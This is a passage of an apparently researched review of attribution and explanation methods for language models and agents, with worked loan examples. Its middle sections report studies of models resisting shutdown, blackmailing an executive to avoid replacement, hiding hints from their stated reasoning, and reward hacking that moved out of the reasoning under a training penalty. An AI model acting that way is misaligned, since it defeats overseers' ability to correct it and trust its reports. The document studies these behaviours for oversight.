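1. They made 32 versions of the text, keeping or deleting each sentence at random with equal probability.
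2. For each version, they calculated the probability *p* that the model would give its original answer.
3. They converted *p* to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which has no upper or lower limit and therefore suits a linear model better.
4. They fitted a linear model with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and used the weights as the sentences' scores.

This is essentially LIME with equal weights for all versions. It can work with fewer versions than there are sentences because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. The number of versions needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for most of the effect.

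Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by deleting the highest-scoring sentences to see how far the probability of the answer fell, and by using the scores to predict the effects of new random deletions. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes the same two tests for judging such methods. With 32 versions, ContextCite matched or outperformed deleting sentences one at a time and methods based on attention, gradients or similarity of meaning. The tests covered three datasets and two small models that are now dated.

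The scores show what led to a statement, which may differ from what supports it. If a model misreads a sentence, a search for supporting evidence may find nothing, but ContextCite can identify that sentence. In tests where instructions hidden in a document took over the model's answer, ContextCite ranked them first more than 95% of the time. An operator who sees a strange answer can therefore start by checking the top-ranked sentence.

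Scoring takes about 32 times as much compute as producing the original answer, though the runs can be done in parallel. Scoring further statements from the same answer takes very little extra compute. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored single words, the predictions were less accurate, possibly because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

For the loan letter, a linear fit over all combinations of deletions gives 0.75 for income and 0.25 each for the record and the home, the same as the equal-weight LIME fit to the lender's rule. Unlike deleting one sentence at a time, the fit gives the record and the home some credit, but it does not show that either would have been enough. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect linear scores to be least reliable when many sentences repeat the same information. They suggest leaving a few versions out of the fit and checking whether the scores predict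 them.

A relevant sentence can get a low score. The model may have learned the same fact in training, or it may have used the sentence earlier in its answer. Suppose it writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. The source sentence that gave his birth year may get no credit for his age, because the model could calculate the age from what it had already written.

### Sentences that matter only together

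Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, introduced a method that looks for combinations of inputs. For a text with *n* parts, which may be words or sentences, the analyst:

1. replaces random sets of parts with a placeholder and records the model's output for each version;
2. trains gradient boosted trees, a series of small decision trees whose outputs add up, to predict the output from the parts that are present;
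3. converts the trees into a list of single and joint effects and keeps the strongest, of which about 200 were enough in two tests;
4. refits those effects to the recorded outputs if this improves the predictions.

Joint effects can express the lender's rule exactly. If 1 stands for a sentence that is present and 0 for one that is missing, then

approve = income × record + income × home − income × record × home

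The additive scores explain 73% of the variance in the decisions, and this formula explains all of it.

The method saves model calls because language models' joint effects tend to form hierarchies. If three parts have a strong effect together, pairs of them usually do as well. In two tasks, removing one part from a strong combination left another strong combination more than 80% of the time. Trees suit this pattern because they build up combinations one part at a time.

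Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times *n* log<sub>2</sub> *n* versions in their main comparison. For 100 parts, the methods need roughly these numbers of calls:

| Method | What it estimates | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one part at a time | effect of each single deletion | 101 |
| ContextCite | one additive score per part | 32 to 256 |
| ProxySPEX | single and joint effects | 1,300 to 5,300 |
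| SPEX, its predecessor | single and joint effects | 20,000 |

On four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs about 15% to 25% better than an additive model. ProxySPEX kept improving with more calls, while the additive model stopped improving. Removing the parts that ProxySPEX ranked highest changed the output over 20% more than removing the additive model's choices. ProxySPEX works less well when a combination of parts matters but its smaller subsets do not.

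The output can be hard to use because, as Butler and colleagues concede, joint effects are harder to read than single scores. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) also notes that the people whose judgements served as a check had marked a plain set of relevant words, not a list of logical combinations. An operator may get more from the top few combinations, and can test each one by deleting it.

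Newer methods need even less computation. ProxySHAP, from *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026), calculates the scores directly from the trees. ProxySPEX discards weak effects before calculating the scores, which would take much longer if it kept them all.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate the effect of deleting each token on its own, using a number of model calls that does not grow with the length of the prompt. They make tokens partly present by weakening their attention scores. A gradient shows how the output responds to a slight weakening of each token, and they weaken random combinations of tokens to find how that response changes as the weakening increases. They then directly test the tokens whose estimates are least certain.

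Their proof assumes that the joint effects of tokens shrink quickly as more tokens are involved. Liaw and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this in Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model by current standards. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a customer of a closed model cannot use it. In the loan letter, it would also give both the record and the home a score of zero, because it estimates the effect of each deletion on its own.

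### Explaining a worrying action by editing the prompt

Sometimes the operator suspects that the instructions influenced a model's behaviour, and has a few specific explanations to compare. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Palisade Research, 2025) tested whether language models would interfere with their own shutdown, and some did so to finish a task. One explanation was that the models valued their survival. Another was that the user had asked them to solve maths problems and to allow a shutdown, without making clear which took priority.

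Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, compared these explanations using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model fetched maths problems with a command and had to submit all its answers at the end. On the third fetch, it learned that using the command again would shut it down. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted it as complying only if its very next action was to use the command. They ran each version 1,000 times:

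| Version | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with a shutdown message | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

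If self-preservation had been the main cause of the model's behavior, the threat of being wiped should have lowered compliance, and the model should also have resisted shutdown after finishing the task, but neither happened. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs each.

The model complied in 7% of runs, but the other 93% were not necessarily sabotage, because reading a file or trying to submit answers early also counted as non-compliance. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage. The perfect scores are also uncertain. A model that resisted in 0.3% of runs would have about a 5% chance of showing no resistance in 1,000 runs, but would resist about 3,000 times in a million runs.

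The rise from 84% to 100% followed two simultaneous edits to the instruction. The new version stated what took precedence, and it also told the model to keep using the command, because the model had sometimes stopped acting altogether, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. We therefore cannot tell from this experiment how much of the last 16 points came from clearer priorities.

It is also unclear whether the model took the threat seriously. In 33% of the non-compliant runs without an advance instruction, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. With the advance instruction, this rose to 89%, but there were far fewer non-compliant runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that the models may have a mild preference for survival that clear instructions override. They conclude only that this test is too sensitive to wording to reveal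 one.

Palisade also tried clearer instructions, which reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it. Its later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Resistance differed a lot between models and also depended on how clear the instruction was. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

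Some readers of the Google study objected that its explanation was not reassuring. They argued that a model that resists shutdown to finish a task is already reasoning in the way safety researchers fear, and that nobody can write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. One of the study's researchers replied that a goal the user sets in the prompt is much easier to control than one the model carries from task to task. The shutdown experiments cannot settle this, because the model's goal came from the prompt.

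If an edit stops a behaviour, the edited text mattered, but other causes may have mattered too. For example, a loan applicant with a high income but no credit record or home is approved once she buys a home, even though her income was also essential.

### Resampling written reasoning

In tests by Anthropic, models blackmailed an executive to avoid replacement, even when they had no other conflict with the company. Some models wrote "Self-preservation is critical" before acting, and an operator might take that sentence for the cause of the blackmail. An analyst can measure how much a written sentence affects what the model does next, though whether a model's stated reasons are faithful is a larger question.

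Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, developed a way to do this for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. For each sentence of the reasoning, they:

1. cut the text just before the sentence and let the model continue from there to a final answer, 100 times;
2. set aside continuations that begin with a sentence of similar meaning;
3. compare the remaining answers with those from 100 continuations that keep the original sentence.

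They applied this method to 20 solutions that a 14-billion-parameter model wrote for difficult maths problems. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, and each sentence takes about 100 continuations to analyse, so a full analysis of an average solution takes about 14,400. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step affected the answer more than sentences that did calculations or recalled facts.

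In one problem, a model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculated 20, from five digits at four bits each, which is wrong because the leading zero does not count. Its 13th sentence was a plan to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and the chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply there. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, did not detect this sentence's importance because the model had not yet done the conversion.

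With at most 100 usable continuations on each side, the margin of error for a single sentence can be 14 percentage points or more. A sentence can also seem unimportant because the model would have reached the same idea later without it. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fully handle such cases.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by resampling repeatedly until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the reasoning. It studied 20 pieces of reasoning from each of four models, all of which led to blackmail. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changed the outcome. The KL divergence was 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of only about 2 to 4 percentage points for a yes/no outcome near 50%. Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove and had a larger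 effect.

This is good evidence that the sentences about survival did not cause much of the blackmail. It is weaker evidence about the motive, because the threat of replacement could influence a model that never writes about it. An analyst would have to remove the threat from the prompt to test its effect.

Macar and colleagues demonstrated such a hidden influence with multiple-choice questions. They added a hint that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer, and picked reasoning that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint, gave the model the question and the first part of that reasoning, and let it continue 100 times. The more of the reasoning they included, the more often the model chose the professor's answer. The rise was usually gradual, so an operator could not have traced the hint's influence to a single sentence.

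The wording of an edit matters here too. Sentences that the researchers wrote to discourage blackmail, and sentences from other models, had almost no effect on the outcome. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail. So if an operator inserts a warning and sees no change, the model may still respond to the same thought when it arises naturally.

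The same approach can help show how a forbidden factor enters a decision. Macar and colleagues had a small model decide whether to interview job candidates whose résumés differed only in the name, which suggested the candidate's sex and ethnicity. They generated 500 pieces of reasoning for each version, resampled once from every sentence, and measured the average effect of each group of similar sentences on the decision. Sentences calling the candidate overqualified, for instance, pushed the model strongly towards rejection. Comparing decisions across names would have shown only that the name mattered. The resampling helped explain how, because it showed that the names changed how often the model used some of these arguments.

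All of this requires a model whose reasoning the analyst can cut off and then continue from that point. The researchers used open-weight models.

### Agents with long histories

An agent is a language model that acts in many steps, using tools such as databases or e-mail. Its latest message may depend on something a customer wrote 20 messages earlier, through several lookups and summaries. Attribution methods that examine the whole history at once tend to trace the message back only to the most recent of these steps.

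*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline agent that promised a customer a full refund from travel insurance. The standard method attributed the promise to the preceding tool result, which confirmed the cancellation but did not mention insurance. The promise actually came from the customer's health problem and an insurance entry in a database. The paper's tool, also called Tokengeist, finds the messages that a statement draws on, then repeats the search for each of those messages until it reaches something the user or developer supplied.

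On customer-service conversations, this raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87%. Tokengeist needs only the transcript and uses a small open model for the tracing, so it works on agents whose own models are closed. However, other language models produced the answer key for the test, so the 87% measures agreement with those models about where information came from. Tang and colleagues note that the answer key may differ from what happened inside the agent.

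To find out whether a step caused a failure, the analyst has to change that step and rerun the agent from there. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) does this with search agents, deleting one of ten retrieved documents at one step and replaying everything after it. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces steps to find small repairs that turn a failure into a success. For teams of agents, *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a method that keeps the history fixed and samples alternative messages from one agent.

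Replays are easy to misread. If an agent repeats step 2 of 10, it also repeats steps 3 to 10, and the result may improve because it happens to do better at step 7. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the last step at which a fresh attempt still clearly changes the outcome. If a failure needs two mistakes, correcting either one prevents it, so each looks fully responsible. Shapley values divide the responsibility between them, and in a simulated case with two equally responsible steps, the values were 0.44 and 0.45. Shah has tested the method only on simulated processes with known causes.

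In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested how well current models diagnose an agent's failures. They used 62 failed runs from a simulated online shop, averaging 66 steps each. Each model read a failed run and proposed one replacement action. The researchers restored the shop to its earlier state, substituted the proposed action and let the agent continue five times. As a control, they also let the agent continue five times from its original action.

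The control matters because some failures disappear without any correction. When the researchers picked a random step and repeated the original action, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over its control, though its lead over the others was not statistically significant. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Canale and Soulis caution that an effective repair may be at a different step from the one where things first went wrong.

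Five continuations per version are enough to estimate an average over 62 failures, but not to analyze one incident, where the standard error can reach 32 points. Measuring the effect of all 66 steps to within 5 points could take about 50,000 replays. An operator would normally have to pick a few suspicious steps, perhaps with a tool like Tokengeist, and test only those.

Replay also requires restoring the agent's environment to its earlier state. The simulated shop behaves identically every time, but a real agent may have sent e-mails that people have since answered. Shah's method does not cover tools with such side effects. An operator who has recorded every tool result can feed the recordings back to the agent, but only until the agent makes a tool call whose result was not recorded.

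A model that is good at explaining failures afterwards may be worse at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points when the runs were already known to have failed, but by only 30.6 points when it monitored the same runs step by step and could intervene once. It often used that intervention early to make the agent look something up, so the agent could still make the same mistake later. Three other models showed no clear difference between the two tasks, so the gap may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol.

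## Asking the model to report its own reasons

An operator can ask an agent why it did something in one message, while measuring the effect of every step in its run can take tens of thousands of replays. For explanations deeper than an influence measure, the Future of Life Institute's survey suggested training a system to output both an answer and a report that helps the operator evaluate it. The idea comes from Paul Christiano's 2016 essay *The informed oversight problem*. The system could write more when a decision was risky or uncertain, and the operator could ask follow-up questions.

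Language models now write explanations of their own decisions whenever a user asks. Training them to write good explanations is harder, because a grader who cannot see the reasons for a decision can only judge whether the explanation sounds right.

### Plausible and faithful reports

A model's report of its reasons can be plausible without being faithful, meaning that the reasons would make sense of the decision but did not determine it. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Walk the Talk?*. They asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. One was an intelligent, compassionate 54-year-old man, and the other was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. The model chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. Its explanations often cited skills, personality and age, but never the candidates' sex.

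The researchers then swapped the sexes and changed nothing else. The model now chose the 54-year-old, who had become a woman, 70% of the time, and the younger candidate's share fell from 74% to 30%. With 100 trials per version, the margin of error for this difference is about 12 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. One explanation in the first version was that only the younger candidate had problem-solving skills. One in the second was that the older candidate probably had more experience. Either reason would be plausible by itself, but the ages and skills were the same in both versions.

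### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting a cause of their own:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. They ask again with a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)".
3. If the answer changes to B, they conclude that the hint caused the change.
4. They check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues used this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they rearranged the worked examples in the prompt so that their correct answer was always (A). Biases of this kind lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by up to 36 percentage points. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations for answers that followed a bias, and only one mentioned the bias.

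Reasoning models also often fail to mention what influenced their answers. Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two of them with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier findings in which reasoning models denied seeing any hint while using it.

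Newer measurements distinguish the reasoning from the final answer, which may be all that a user sees. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models and collected 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint. In more than half of them, the final answer did not mention the hint. In 11.8%, neither the answer nor the reasoning did. When the hint was a professor's opinion, models mentioned it in both places 58.8% of the time, but they mostly mentioned hints involving unethical information only in the reasoning.

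*Lie to Me* (2026) found an even wider gap in three models:

| Model | Reasoning mentions the hint | Answer mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

These figures come from a keyword search, so they are only a rough guide. The choice of judge can change the result considerably. When a Claude Sonnet model judged the explanations in the same study, it rated 69.7% as faithful, while keyword patterns combined with another language model gave 82.6%. For hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people, the two methods differed by 43 points. The higher rates in 2026 don't prove that models have become more faithful since 2025, because the hints, models and judges all differed.

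A model can also choose the hinted answer without using the hint. Suppose a model gets 30% of four-option questions wrong and spreads its errors evenly. Without a hint, it will choose any particular wrong option 10% of the time. If a hint toward that option raises the rate to 40%, the model would have given about a quarter of those answers anyway, and an explanation that omits the hint may be correct in those cases. Comparing each answer with the model's answer to the same question without the hint identifies most of these cases.

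*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This could happen if a hint prompts a model to reconsider a step, and the model then finds an argument that actually leads it to the answer. The written argument would be incomplete but not invented. This is a fair objection to calling all such reasoning false, but it doesn't help an operator looking for a forbidden factor, since the reasoning may omit that factor.

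Researchers can also insert the cause of an answer into the model's reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted sentences telling the model to leave an expected item, such as Einstein, out of its answer. Some gave a mild reason, such as pseudo-scientific groups having misused Einstein's name, and others gave an outrageous one, such as hatred of humans. As the title indicates, the inserted reasoning affected the answers, but the models did not disclose it. An operator who can see a model's reasoning should therefore read it rather than rely on the explanation in the final answer.

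### Comparing claimed with measured influence

A planted hint tests whether a model reports one known cause, but real decisions usually have several. Matton and colleagues developed a method that covers all the main facts in a question. A second language model lists these facts and rewrites the question with one of them changed or removed. The researchers then measure two things for each fact:

- its measured effect, which is how far changing it shifts the probabilities of the model's answers;
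- its claimed effect, which is how often the model's explanations cite it as a reason.

The faithfulness score is the correlation between how much each fact affects the model's answers and how often the model's explanations cite that fact. The method needs only the model's answers, so it also works on closed models. To save queries, it assumes that similar facts, such as the sex of different candidates, have effects of similar size across questions.

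A single score can hide the omission an operator cares about most. Suppose a lender uses a language model, and tests give these results:

| Fact | Measured effect | Explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 | 100% |
| Credit record | 0.3 | 60% |
| Home ownership | 0.2 | 40% |
| Nationality | 0.2 | 0% |

The explanations never cite nationality, although it matters as much as home ownership. The correlation is still 0.91, which looks excellent, and halving every figure in the last column would not change it.

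Matton and colleagues therefore also looked at which kinds of facts were misrepresented in explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions designed to reveal social bias, some explanations hid the bias and others hid the influence of safety measures. On medical questions, some contained misleading claims about which evidence had affected the answer. Newer models have replaced all three, so an operator would have to repeat the measurements on the model in use.

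### A penalty on written reasoning

Training can make written reasoning less informative. Yanda Chen and colleagues trained a model on questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers, and rewarded it for choosing those answers. The model learned to choose them more than 99% of the time. In most versions of the experiment, its reasoning mentioned the hint in under 2% of cases, although it was never penalized for doing so.

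Google later applied such a penalty by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacks also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks earn a high grade by exploiting flaws in the grading. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

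Meanwhile, features of the model's solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. If the number of hacks rose by the same proportion, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell from 89 to 80. An operator who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have seen a 61% improvement while the problem was getting worse.

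In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. However, this was one small run, and Google did not release any model from it. Dragan and Popa cite it as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. An operator who buys a model cannot tell from its reasoning whether the developer followed the same policy, and should ask.

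Some models can also adjust their reasoning on request. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model on a benchmark of this ability. Google had not measured it at release because the benchmark did not exist yet. The more control a model has over its written reasoning, the less an operator can conclude when that reasoning omits a topic.

### Models that report how they weigh things

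None of this shows that self-reports are empty. To find out how much information they carry, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave two models preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between two items of one kind. Macbeth, for instance, was buying a flat. The items differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and +100. A character always chose the item with the higher total:

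total = Σ weight of attribute × value of attribute

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the weights behind them. They then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the weights the models were using. In separate conversations, where the models could not see their earlier choices, the researchers asked how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The models could not infer the answers from common sense, since Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

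The reported weights had these correlations with the weights that the models used:

| Reports from | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| the original model, which had not learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| the model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| the same model after practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports about half the characters and tested them on the other half. This training also improved the models' reports about preferences they already had.

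A correlation of 0.54 is much better than guessing but not very reliable for a single attribute. If the weights followed a bell curve, the model's reports would get the direction of an attribute's effect right about 68% of the time before the practice and about 77% after it. Even after the practice, an operator who asked whether a long credit record had counted for or against an applicant would get the wrong answer almost a quarter of the time.

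Correct weights may not be enough to explain a decision, either. In the points version of the loan rule, lowering the cut-off from three to two would make a high income enough by itself, even though the weights would stay the same. An applicant given only the weights therefore could not work out whether she needs a second advantage.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe what their internal features represent, how their activations affect one another, and how much particular words in the input influence the output. They used the outputs of existing interpretability methods as the correct answers, so a model trained this way may learn those methods' mistakes. Tens of thousands of examples were enough for the models to answer some new questions correctly. A model trained to explain itself generally did better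 than another model trained to explain it, even when the other model was much more capable. This suggests a model has some useful access to its own workings.

Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage on a different task. They used the results of real prompt edits to train models to predict whether an edit would change their behaviour. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each learned to predict their own behaviour and each other's. Each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The results may differ because an outsider can often guess the effect of an edit from the text, but cannot guess what an internal feature represents.

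The training worked well. It improved the models' answers to the question "If the hint were removed from the prompt, would your answer change?", although none of the training examples were about planted hints. But they were only about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same conversation and had no special training. An operator who wants a guess about what influenced a model may do as well by asking another capable model.

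Training on hints alone may produce a narrower skill. Hase and Potts (2026), cited by Karvonen and colleagues, trained models to write more faithful reasoning. Their method improved results by 35 percentage points when the prompt contained a hint but by only 2 points on more general benchmark questions. An operator therefore learns little about a model's reports on loan applications from a supplier's claim that the model reports hints honestly.

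### Whether a report helps predict the next answer

A self-report may also be useful if it helps someone predict what the model will do in other cases. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tests this by showing an observer a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question. The observer predicts the model's answer to the changed version, then reads the model's explanation and predicts again. The improvement in the second prediction measures how much the explanation helped.

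The result depends on which changed cases the observer has to predict. Suppose an observer knows that the lender refused the applicant with three noes, and guesses that it would refuse everyone else too. A report then gives low income as the reason, so the observer now expects approval for everyone with a high income. Here are the correct predictions for the other seven combinations:

| Answers changed | Correct without the report | Correct with the report |
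|---|---|---|
| one | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| two | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| three | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

The report raises the total from four to six but worsens the predictions for the most similar applicants. The report was true, since a low income is enough for a refusal, but the observer wrongly assumed that a high income is enough for approval.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) concludes that language models' self-explanations help observers predict their behaviour. In a test with Qwen3-32B, the benefit shrank as the new cases differed from the original in more respects. The loan example showed the opposite pattern, but this result makes sense if explanations mostly describe the model's behaviour near one case. The paper also compares self-explanations with explanations that other models wrote for the same answers. This control is important because any sensible commentary on a case might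 help an observer.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs a similar test with people and models as observers. It notes that a small improvement may only mean that the observers were already predicting well without the explanation, and that explanations can occasionally mislead them.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write open-ended explanations of their behaviour. These helped weaker observers but misled stronger ones, because the explanations made specific predictions that sounded confident but were often wrong. Stronger observers could have done better by relying on the conversation alone.

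### When a report needs a test

Like an influence report, a self-report can be a good source of leads when they take little effort to check. A developer who asks why an agent deleted a file may learn about a confusing instruction, reword it and run the agent again. If the agent deletes the file again, the developer has lost a few minutes.

Omissions from a report are harder to interpret. Suppose nationality influences 10% of a model's refusals. The model mentions nationality, in its reasoning or its answer, in 88% of those cases and in no others. If a refusal does not mention nationality, the chance that it mattered falls from 10% to about 1.3%. But if the model never mentions nationality, as GPT-3.5 never mentioned sex in the nurse example, the chance stays at 10%. In Young's tests, hints were mentioned about 88% of the time, but an operator has no reason to assume the same rate for nationality,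 which a developer may have trained the model not to mention.

An operator therefore needs to change the input and rerun the model before relying on a report to clear it of using a forbidden factor, to justify a contested refusal or to decide whether to keep the system running. The test has to match the claim:

| Claim in the report | Test |
|---|---|
| "Her low income was enough for a refusal." | Keep the income low and vary everything else |
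| "She would have got the loan with a higher income." | Raise the income and change nothing else |
| "Her nationality played no part." | Change only the nationality |

For the applicant with three noes, the first claim is true and the second is false. An operator who tested the first claim by raising the applicant's income would see another refusal and might wrongly conclude that income played no part. Each test of a language model must also be repeated enough times to distinguish an effect from chance.

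The third test covers only this applicant. Nationality might still affect decisions about people closer to the cut-off, so an operator who wants to rule this out across the whole system has to repeat the test on many applications. The operator should also look for indirect signs of nationality, such as a name or a place of birth.

Some of a model's claims about its reasons are hard to test in isolation. If an agent reports that it behaved well because it wanted to help, and not because it suspected it was being tested, no single edit to the prompt changes only its suspicion. Readings of its activations may provide further evidence, but they have not proved reliable enough to confirm the report. An operator can still test the agent's behaviour under varied conditions and decide what to let it do based on those results instead of its stated motive.

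## Whether explanations help operators decide better

An accurate explanation may still not help the person who reads it. A loan officer might ignore it, misunderstand it, or find it so convincing that she stops checking the model's advice. Experiments on how people use explanations measure different things: how much people say they trust a system, how often they agree with it, how well they can predict its outputs, how many of its errors they catch, and how many of their final decisions are right. An explanation can improve one of these and worsen another.

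Suppose a loan officer decides on 100 applications after seeing a model's advice, and either approval or refusal is the right answer in each case. She accepts more of the advice, good and bad, when it comes with an explanation:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice she accepts | 85% | 95% |
| Wrong advice she accepts | 50% | 75% |
| Her correct decisions if the model is right 80% of the time | 78 | 81 |
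| Her correct decisions if the model is right 60% of the time | 71 | 67 |

With the better model, the explanation leads the operator to make three more correct decisions, although she now catches only 5 of the model's 20 errors instead of 10. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance. With the worse model, the same change in behaviour leads to four fewer correct decisions. Her agreement with the model, and presumably her trust in it, rises in both cases, so neither is evidence that the explanation helped.

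Some studies cannot detect over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its researchers acknowledge using only cases where the advice was correct, so a participant who accepted all the advice without reading it would have done very well.

### Overriding wrong advice

Most experiments concern the decision to follow or override a recommendation. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that earlier studies that found explanations helpful had used models that were more accurate than the people they advised. In one of those studies, people working alone correctly classified 51% of hotel reviews as genuine or deceptive, the model 87%, and people with the model's help about 75%. Because the model alone was more accurate than people with its help, anything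 that persuaded them to follow it more often would have raised their score.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the model and people were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. People who saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the model, as chosen by LIME, reached 88%, not significantly different from the 89% without highlights.

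This near-zero effect combined two opposite ones. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily spot the model's mistakes. Explanations written by a human expert did not significantly improve accuracy either, but on the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw one kind of expert explanation found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

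A trial with clinicians tested a more dangerous situation, in which the model was systematically biased. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused it. Half of them also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Without any AI, they were right 73% of the time. The models changed this by the following numbers of percentage points:

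| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith's account of the trial for the University of Michigan, describes one biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. The heatmaps pointed to irrelevant features such as low bone density, which should have been a warning. The heatmaps reduced the harm by 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The trial therefore doesn't exclude a useful benefit, but even a 7.2-point reduction would have left the clinicians about four points worse off than with no AI.

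Later work on heatmaps suggests the same conclusion. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans each. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The second increase was not statistically significant.

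Explanations in words have produced a better result. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a bare diagnosis.

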